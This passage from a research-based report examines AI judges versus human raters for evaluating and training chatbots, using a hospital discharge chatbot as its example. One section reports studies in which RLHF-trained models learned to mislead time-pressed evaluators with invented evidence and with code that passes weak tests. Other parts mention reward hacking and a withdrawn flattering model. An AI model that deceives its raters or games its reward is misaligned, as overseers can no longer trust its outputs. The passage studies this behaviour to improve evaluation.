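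Kim's main contribution is a formula for the number of human ratings a study needs. Let n* be the number it would need without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If a researcher wants the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7, then with 2,000 judge ratings the study needs only 65 human ratings. However many outputs the judge rates, the number can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. For the discharge chatbot, R² is only 0.43, so a researcher would need at least 114 human ratings for the same precision.

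The design can also direct people to the outputs where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. In her own example, a judge rates 1,000 outputs, half of a kind where R² is 0.8 and half of a kind where it is 0.3. The fewest human ratings that can match 200 is then 94, with people rating 33 outputs of the first kind and 61 of the second.

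Most of that saving comes from having a judge at all, since by the same formula, sampling both kinds equally would take about 101 ratings. The largest saving Kim reports from unequal sampling is 12.9%, and it is barely 2% when the two kinds differ only moderately. A bad allocation, such as 150 of the predictable kind and 45 of the other, takes 195 human ratings to reach the same precision.

The researcher must also estimate R² from a pilot study. In the example with 65 human ratings, if the true R² were 0.4 rather than the assumed 0.7, the study would have the precision of about 106 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of R².

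### How little a judge can save at the frontier

Better statistics can't raise these savings much. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is already optimal when scores are yes or no, people rate a random sample, and the estimate must be right on average without modelling how scores depend on the content of each question. Under these conditions, no method can multiply the effective number of human ratings by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones.

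Their main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. Then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2, so even unlimited judge ratings reduce the number of human ratings a developer needs by at most half. This limit matters most for a newly released model, which may well be better than any model available to judge it.

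The theorem doesn't cover the discharge judge, because the judge agrees with the pharmacist 86% of the time and the chatbot succeeds only 70% of the time. But the general formula still limits the multiplier to 1.75. The table applies the formula to chatbots of different quality, assuming that the judge's error rates on good and bad explanations don't change from one chatbot to another.

| Truly acceptable | Judge reports | Judge agrees with pharmacist | 200 human ratings are worth at most |
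|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 79% | 322 |
| 70% | 80% | 86% | 350 |
| 90% | 91% | 93% | 320 |
| 98% | 96% | 96% | 240 |

The theorem applies in the last row, where the judge is least useful although its agreement is highest. Of 1,000 explanations, 20 are bad. The judge catches 12 of them but also rejects 28 good ones, so most of its rejections are false alarms. In an extreme case, a judge that accepted 95% of explanations at random would agree 90.5% of the time with a pharmacist who also accepted 95%. Its ratings would be useless even though their average was exactly right, because the developer would need the pharmacist's ratings to know that the average was right.

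Uncorrected scores can also rank models in the wrong order. If an older model is the judge and its answers serve as the answer key, a better model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and his co-authors prove that for yes-or-no questions, the ranking is exactly reversed when every evaluated model gets right all the questions that the judge gets right.

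They calculated the best possible multiplier on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. The models tested are now old, but the theorem also applies to current ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can in theory reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a factor of 4, instead of 2. This may apply to checking a dose against a pharmacist's reference explanation. The theorem covers any cheap substitute for the right rater, including crowd workers standing in for pharmacists. Halving the number of ratings is still valuable when experts are scarce, though a study that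 needed hundreds of ratings will still need hundreds.

### A test for replacing a rater

Researchers sometimes need to decide whether a model may replace a human rater, rather than produce an estimate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for making this decision. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 outputs.

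Suppose three pharmacists each rate the same 100 explanations. The test sets aside the first pharmacist and checks, for each explanation, whether she or the model judge is closer to the other two. If they are equally close, both get credit. Say the judge is at least as close on 80 explanations and the pharmacist on 88. Because the judge is cheaper, the test allows it to trail by a margin, which Calderon and colleagues set at 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against trained workers and 10 against crowd workers. Here the judge trails by 8 points, and a significance test indicates that the true gap is smaller than 20, so the judge "wins" against her. The procedure repeats this for the other two pharmacists, corrects for multiple tests, and approves the judge if it wins against at least half of the pharmacists.

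The verdict depends heavily on the allowance. The judge in the example won despite being worse than the pharmacist, but with an allowance of 10 points, the same ratings would not have let it win. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance across ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset if the allowance was above 30 points, and all of them failed on every dataset but one if it was below 5. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most, but mistakes in expert work are often the most harmful, so a developer would have good reason to choose a smaller allowance for doses.

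None of the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, passed on MT-Bench, the dataset behind the popular claim of human-level agreement. This may be partly because the human raters gave the same verdict on only 66% of comparisons, and models rarely pass when raters are inconsistent. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour, but these models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

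*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people rated different outputs. It repeatedly replaces one human rating per output with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel stays about as high. Models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on a model's ratings once it has passed the test. This goes too far when the goal is to estimate an average, because a judge whose only errors are accepting answers it should reject could pass and still overstate the chatbot's quality. A developer would still need the correction, and should keep the human ratings to compute it.

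### Random samples, stable judges and the right target

The correction depends on how the sample was chosen. If the pharmacist rates 200 short, simple letters on which the judge is too high by only 4 points, the corrected estimate will be 76% instead of 70%, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake. Kim's design allows some outputs a higher chance of selection, but the researcher must know these chances. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge must also be independent of the ratings used to correct it. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the pharmacist on those 200 ratings, the measured error will be too small, so the developer should use separate ratings to adjust the prompt.

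The judge has to stay the same as well. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time when temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 0, but as little as 70% of the time when it was 1. Such randomness makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the settings are the same for all outputs. Changing the model can bias it. If the provider replaces the judge with a stricter version that accepts 75% of the remaining explanations, subtracting the old judge's error of 10 points gives 65%, which is too low. To measure the new error, the new judge can rate the same 200 explanations, and the pharmacist's earlier ratings can be reused. If the chatbot itself changes, its explanations are new, so the pharmacist has to provide new ratings.

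*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that methods that rely on fixed error rates can also give biased or unstable results when a judge is more accurate on some outputs than on others. It offers a version that treats groups of outputs separately.

All these methods take the human ratings as the standard. Kim says so, and adds that her framework does not deal with unreliable raters. If the pharmacist overlooks a missing blood test, the correction will adjust the judge towards her mistake. So the 70% estimates the share of explanations that this pharmacist would accept.

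### Why the correction stops at ratings

The method estimates the average of Y, which can be anything researchers measure. If Y is the pharmacist's verdict, the result is an estimate of the average verdict. Whether patients take the right dose is a different variable, and its average could be below 70%, or above it if many patients work out the dose from poor explanations. More ratings, from people or models, add no data on whether patients take the right dose.

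A developer could change Y to whether the patient takes the right dose. Researchers would record this for 200 randomly chosen patients and combine the results with the judge's ratings of 10,000 other explanations. The estimate would then be about behaviour, but the judge's ratings would barely reduce the number of patients needed unless they predicted behaviour well. Suppose 64% of patients take the right dose after an explanation that the judge accepts and 44% after one that it rejects. Despite this considerable difference, the squared correlation is only about 0.03, so the developer would still have to observe the 200 patients, and the 10,000 judge ratings would add only about as much precision as five more.

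## Training experiments: human feedback, human deliberation and AI feedback

A pharmacist's ratings can correct an AI judge's average score, but the judge's errors are harder to deal with when a developer trains a chatbot on its ratings. Training makes the chatbot produce more of whatever scores well, including explanations that the judge overrates, so a mistake that affects a few ratings before training can affect many afterwards. The same is true when the ratings come from people.

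### RLHF step by step

As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the starting point for RLHF is a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters for the discharge chatbot then choose between two explanations of the same letter, A and B, and the reward model learns from thousands of their picks to give every explanation a score. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired comparisons:

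probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two explanations have equal scores, the probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, the probability that they prefer it is 73%, and with a 2-point difference it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. Because only differences count, adding 5 to both scores would not change the probabilities. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer this explanation to another, but doesn't show that it is good enough for patients.

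In the last step, the chatbot writes new explanations, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring explanations more likely. If nothing limits this process, the chatbot can end up writing strange text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used this version:

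objective = (1 − β) × average score − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. If β is one third, the objective is highest when the chatbot writes A 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, the value Lee and colleagues chose, that share rises to almost 100%.

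Some newer methods skip parts of this process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the rater: RLAIF and Constitutional AI

In RLAIF, a language model picks the better answer, and the later steps can stay the same. Lee and colleagues gave a model the instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked it to explain which answer was better. They then used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as a graded label, such as 60% to 40%, whereas a single human pick gives only a winner. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, because the smallest model they tested chose the same position 56% of the time regardless of the content.

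They also tried having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, instead of using the usual reward model. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as the chatbot's answers change.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, uses written principles to guide AI feedback. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data for RLHF. It has two stages. In the first, the model answers a question, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it, often several times, and developers train it on the final versions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and developers use these picks to train a reward model. In the original experiment, the AI's picks covered only harmlessness,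 while people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness.

A developer of the discharge chatbot could write the principle "begin with what the patient must do today" once, instead of paying raters to express the same preference in thousands of comparisons. People can also read and dispute a written principle much more easily than a reward model.

But the principles people state and the answers they choose can lead to different chatbots, even when both come from the same people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but were a poor guide to which concrete features earned high ratings. Their written comments were more informative. For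 example, people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback. They trained small versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. For each task, one model learned from existing human preference data and another from the preferences of a much larger PaLM 2 model. Three people then ranked each set of answers, without ties. The table shows how often raters preferred one model to another, before and after a statistical adjustment for answer length. The starting model had ordinary training on examples but no reinforcement learning.

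| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback over starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and AI feedback improved the chatbots about equally. Adjusting for length removed more than half of the apparent gain in summaries, because both methods had taught the chatbot to write longer ones. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of answers harmless from the chatbot trained with AI feedback, 76% from the one trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

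The similar results are surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences. On helpful dialogue, these models were right 68% of the time, compared with 76% for those trained on human labels. In another test, Lee and colleagues made AI labels with two prompts. The chatbot trained on labels from the more detailed prompt won 59% of comparisons with the other, even though its reward model was less accurate. A developer choosing between sources of feedback therefore has to train the chatbots and compare their answers, rather than check only the reward models.

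The experiment used short texts and raters who did not need the answers, so it does not show whether AI feedback works as well for specialist tasks or for users who need the answers. The researchers also relied partly on a language model's verdicts to choose the final version of each chatbot, including the one trained on human feedback.

Lee and colleagues estimated from list prices, not their own spending, that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. At those rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary collection would cost about $5,500 with a model or $62,000 with people. Lambert puts the cost in 2026 at less than a cent for an AI label and at least around $1 for a human one, sometimes above $10 per prompt. By these estimates, a human label has gone from costing about 11 times as much as an AI label to more than 100 times as much.

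### What newer experiments and laboratories show

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* (2026) tested whether OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, could label preference data for training a model about ten times its size. On a mixed set of helpful and harmless conversations, the larger model scored 64.4% after training on human labels, 65.9% after training on all of the small model's labels, and 67.7% after training on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about. But the score, called gold reward accuracy, comes from another reward model, so the result does not show that people would prefer the larger model's responses.

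*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both human raters and four model judges to compare its trained chatbot's answers with the starting model's. The chatbot learned from a separate set of criteria for each prompt. By majority verdict of the model judges, it won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3%. For the human raters, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. The human raters called more ties, but excluding ties, they favoured the trained chatbot about as often as the model judges did (85% against 83%). The human raters were not experts, and the test was small.

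Lambert reports that no study has examined the best balance of human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Some research supports sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Published accounts of training support both kinds of feedback, and NVIDIA has combined the two. According to Lambert, many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage, but they rarely publish evidence that would show whether it is. He recommends that beginners start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later.

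Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models and has revised the principles. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its safety policies. Written standards therefore matter to both companies, but it is unclear how much of the models' final behaviour comes from these standards and how much from human feedback.

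### Checkable answers and rubrics

Developers can also train a model without a rater or a judge if a program can check its answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model might earn 1 point for giving the correct number on a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, or 1 point for writing code that passes a set of tests. The method became prominent with reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. People are still involved indirectly, since someone has to provide the answer key or the tests.

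Only part of the discharge chatbot's work can be checked this way. A program could confirm that an explanation states a daily dose of 80 milligrams and mentions a blood test within a week, but it couldn't detect whether the explanation makes the blood test sound optional.

Rubrics extend this approach to such tasks by splitting a broad judgement into smaller ones. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Half of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and half are broader principles, such as using engaging language. A model judge checks the items, and the result becomes the reward.

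Developers usually need a new rubric for each prompt, so they often have a language model write the rubrics. Under one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a reference answer and must write 7 to 20 items, with weights for essential facts and deductions for common mistakes. A rubric makes the judge's task clearer, but when a model both writes and applies it, human judgement may enter only through the reference answer and the instructions.

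Some developers use a judge to point out mistakes as well as to score answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a judge review its Composer 2.5 model's work during training and insert hints where it found common bugs. The model then learned to respond without the hint as it would have with it. Cursor also rewarded the model for correct code.

### What deliberation adds to separate votes

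RLHF treats each pick as a separate vote, which can turn a modest majority into an almost uniform policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer explanations that use the words "heart failure" and 40% prefer explanations that avoid them. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this split into a score difference of 0.41. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.05, the objective is highest when the chatbot uses the majority's wording about 3,300 times as often as the minority's. Developers normally stop training well before that point, but each step moves the chatbot further toward the majority's wording.

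The raters also cannot explain their choices. The former patient disliked the words "heart failure" because nobody had explained them. If she had only voted between two drafts, her vote would have counted against using the words. In a discussion with the pharmacist and the nurse, she could propose keeping the words and explaining them, which neither draft did.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to get principles for a chatbot from the public. About 1,000 American adults voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. This produced more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The researchers looked for statements with support across groups with different opinions, removed duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles. Roughly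 half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution.

The researchers then trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This is good evidence that public input can guide training without an obvious loss of quality. But participants could not reply to each other, so the process was closer to voting on proposals than to deliberation. The researchers also made important choices when they merged and reworded the statements.

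Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) came closer to deliberation in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In their system, the Habermas Machine, members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements intended to express common ground, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms, which the language model used to draft a revised version.

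The research involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The best statements included minority objections while reflecting the majority view. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar effects.

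The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the 56% does not show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator. Members also communicated through the machine instead of talking to each other, and nobody checked their factual claims, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong. The experiment produced political statements rather than a trained chatbot, though a developer could use a similar process to write principles for one.

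Deliberation can also help people define harm. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), people with disabilities helped write a standard for evaluating chatbots. More than 100 took part in five one-hour online workshops, and five further working sessions refined the categories of harm. Contributors with disabilities could veto any category they did not consider meaningful. The standard includes harms that ordinary safety tests tend to miss, such as expressing pity or advising a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done.

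Annotators still disagreed when they used the shared standard. Four annotators with experience of disability labeled 525 answers, two to each answer, and disagreed about 27% of them. Their average kappa was only 0.31, and it was 0.09 for pity. A fifth person settled the disputes, which raised the share of answers counted as harmful from 17.5% to 23.6%. Discussion can therefore produce better categories without settling how they apply to a particular answer. Training on only the final labels would discard the information that these cases were disputed.

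The workshops took roughly 100 hours of participants' time, assuming that each person attended one, plus the work of organising them. For the discharge chatbot, a two-hour meeting of the pharmacist, nurse and former patient would take six hours of their time, enough for raters to make 360 comparisons at a minute each. The meeting may be the better use of that time if a model judge can apply the resulting rule to thousands of explanations, but not if the model misapplies it. Meetings also have risks that separate votes avoid. For example, the former patient might defer to the pharmacist on a question the patient knows more about.

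Researchers can collect some of the reasons behind annotators' judgments without holding a group discussion. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked annotators to compare two answers, mark whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explain their choices, but annotators could not respond to each other. In one version of the training, a model judge received these explanations when it scored new answers to the same prompt. In the other, a reward model learned from all the explanations and then scored answers without them.

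No published experiment seems to have trained one chatbot on people's separate votes and another on the results of a discussion among the same people, then tested both with users. Evidence shows that discussion can change a standard, but it is unknown whether the change makes a chatbot more useful.

### HealthBench: physicians write the rubric and a model applies it

HealthBench, a medical benchmark for chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote rubrics for grading the chatbot's next reply. Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

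A rubric for the discharge letter might give 10 points for the correct number of tablets, 7 for telling the patient to stop ibuprofen and 5 for the blood test, and deduct 8 for implying that the test is optional. A reply that got both medicines right but said "you may want a blood test at some point" would earn 10 + 7 − 8 = 9 of 22 points, or 41%. A rater who liked its friendly tone might score it much higher.

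OpenAI found that HealthBench's judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This check covered 34 criteria that several physicians had approved, while the full test has more than 48,000, most of them written for a single conversation. It is therefore strong evidence that the judge agrees with physicians on the common criteria, but weaker evidence for the rest. HealthBench also does not measure what patients do, because nobody acts on the replies.

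Researchers soon began training models with rubrics of this kind. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues reported relative gains of up to about 30% on HealthBench over a method in which the judge gives one overall rating. Splitting the judgement into parts appears to help, although a model also scored the test.

### Does AI feedback only pass on human judgement?

Defenders of AI feedback can argue that it is indirect human feedback, since models learn from text that people wrote and apply principles that people chose. Some evidence supports this. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, a small model was trained on part of the human preference data, and its labels worked at least as well as the human ones by the study's own measure. The model may have smoothed out inconsistencies between raters.

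Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little consistent bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. More data reduces the noise but not the bias, which the chatbot learns to exploit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers an answer and the probability that the AI judge does.

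Individual preferences are especially difficult to convey to a model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a model some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions and asked it to predict the buyer's other choices. The model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The authors considered this too low for the model to replace human evaluation reliably.

AI feedback can also make a chatbot better than the model that supplies the feedback. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the judge was the same model as the untrained chatbot, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The training used no new human preferences. A model can evidently recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, and training on its own scores makes use of that difference.

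Whether a model can replace raters also depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. If raters only extend the developer's own standard to more cases, a model that applies that standard accurately can replace them. If they provide evidence about something, such as which wording patients understand, the model's judgments must reflect that knowledge too. But if their choices count because the people affected have a right to decide, the developer still has to ask those people, even if a model can predict their answers correctly.

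Ordinary RLHF often fails this last requirement as well. Ziems and colleagues point out that data labellers seldom choose which values to prioritise, because project managers and clients usually decide that.

### Are human raters a safeguard?

Human raters can only reward what they can check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would make a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

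| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Mistaken verdicts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

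Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, yet often passed the simple tests people wrote.

Time pressure probably explains part of the result, since the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The programming experiment rewarded the model in training when its program passed the two easiest tests, rather than using human feedback. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how people check code, but because it was automatic, the result is also a warning about automatic rewards based on weak tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness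 instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

A follow-up has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. The code cut each text to about 480 tokens, so the passage containing the answer was usually missing from the model's input. The reward model did not receive the text at all, so it couldn't detect invented quotations. The model therefore had little chance of working out the right answer and could earn a reward mainly by sounding convincing.

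Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full text to both the reward model and a newer language model. Accuracy then rose with the reward. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the model on the programming task, where the cuts affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common, and that people with little time can't check a long source either. That is a fair point about hurried raters, but the original paper had presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

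Together, the two papers suggest that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing when the person or model giving the reward cannot check them, but the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unknown. The wider risk of training on approval is real, and OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Replacing raters with a model judge helps only if the judge checks more than they do. For the discharge chatbot, a judge that compares every dose with the letter may be a better safeguard than a person who has a minute for each explanation. A pharmacist with enough time to check the doses would also be better than a hurried rater.

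### Training and testing with similar judges

A model judge's score becomes less informative once a chatbot has been trained on it. Suppose the developer rewards the chatbot using the verdicts of the lenient judge from the earlier examples, which reports a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 70%. In the worst case, the chatbot writes no more good explanations than before, but all its bad ones now contain the kind of mistake that the judge overlooks. Out of every 100 explanations, the judge still accepts 68 of the 70 good ones but now accepts all 30 bad ones, so the reported success rate rises from 80% to 98% while the true rate stays at 70%.

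Subtracting the old error of 10 points would not remove this false improvement, so the pharmacist has to rate a new sample. Using a different judge for the test helps only if it makes different mistakes.

The same problem affects benchmarks that test reward models and judges. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), the labels for research reports came from scores by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, so a model could do well by sharing those judges' preferences. To reduce this risk, the researchers had people verify all the labels. They also noted that only one of the 19 models tested had helped produce any of them. Three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports separately and then discussed any differences until they agreed, which is a small form of deliberation.

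*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) took a different precaution in a benchmark for AI agents, using one set of models to generate the agents' attempts at a task and another to judge them. This prevents a judge from scoring its own output too favourably, but several judges can still make the same mistake. Two people also checked a sample and agreed with each other at a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, which does not by itself show that they agreed with the models' labels.

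Using human raters for both training and testing can create the same circularity. If hurried raters reward confident explanations during training, similar raters will probably favor them in the test. A more independent test needs information that the reward did not contain, such as a pharmacist's careful check of the dose or a record of how many tablets patients take.

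## Controlled experiments with real and simulated users

To find out how many tablets patients take after reading an explanation, researchers need an experiment with patients, or at least with people playing patients. The most informative experiments also give the same task to the model alone and to simulated users, to show how well those tests predict the result with people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI (but with ordinary tools such as web search), AI without people, and people with AI. Comparing people with AI to people without it shows whether AI helps, and comparing them to AI alone shows how much of the model's ability they benefit from.

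### Four tests on the same medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran these three conditions and added simulated patients and exam questions. Their ten scenarios describe everyday medical problems. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, out of five ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

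The experiment had 1,298 adult participants in the United Kingdom. Each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

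| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Participants without a model | at most about 48% | no significant difference from those with a model |

The 48% is calculated from the paper's odds ratio, in which people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as participants with a model. Participants with a model did significantly worse on conditions, with a success rate about 0.7 times the control group's, although the paper's abstract says only that they did "no better than the control group". The four groups together identified the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

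### Where the right answer was lost

Information had to pass from the participant to the model and back. When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. So out of 100 cases, there were about 26 in which the model could have named a relevant condition from the full scenario but didn't mention one in conversation, and at least another 34 in which the model mentioned one but the participant's final answer left it out. These counts are approximate because participants could also name conditions that the model had not mentioned.

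To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message described only part of the problem, and in nine of these the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all details a doctor would have asked for.

In another scenario, the patient has bleeding around the brain. Two participants wrote similar messages to GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a well-known warning sign of such bleeding. The paper presents the two replies as an example of inconsistency, but the model may have responded to this difference. If so, its mistake was to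 give the first participant advice without asking how the headache had started.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring rule exaggerates the loss at this step, because an answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched the doctors' list, which gave shorter lists fewer chances to match. But the control group was scored by the same rule and did better.

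The models made some mistakes that the participants did not cause. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Participants could sometimes correct such errors. In the kidney stone scenario, a model misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the participant guided it to the correct answer.

The discharge chatbot would probably lose less information at the start, since it receives the hospital's letter directly. The patient would still have to mention the old box of tablets, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the chatbot. The developer could also design the chatbot to end with one clear instruction instead of several possibilities.

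A model judge's safety ratings can also depend heavily on the information it has about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a judge rated the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated each answer once with no information about the user and once with a professionally written profile. For highly vulnerable users, the average fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile. The gap did not close when the original question included the details that people said they would disclose. Nobody acted on the advice, and the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of experts, so the study can't show how often such advice would cause harm.

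### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than participants' success rate at naming conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

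Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well each scenario went with people, so they were of little use even for predicting which scenarios would go better. This may be partly due to noise, since the tinnitus scenario had only six exam questions and a single answer changed its score by 17 percentage points. Such noise could hide a weak relationship but is less likely to hide a strong one.

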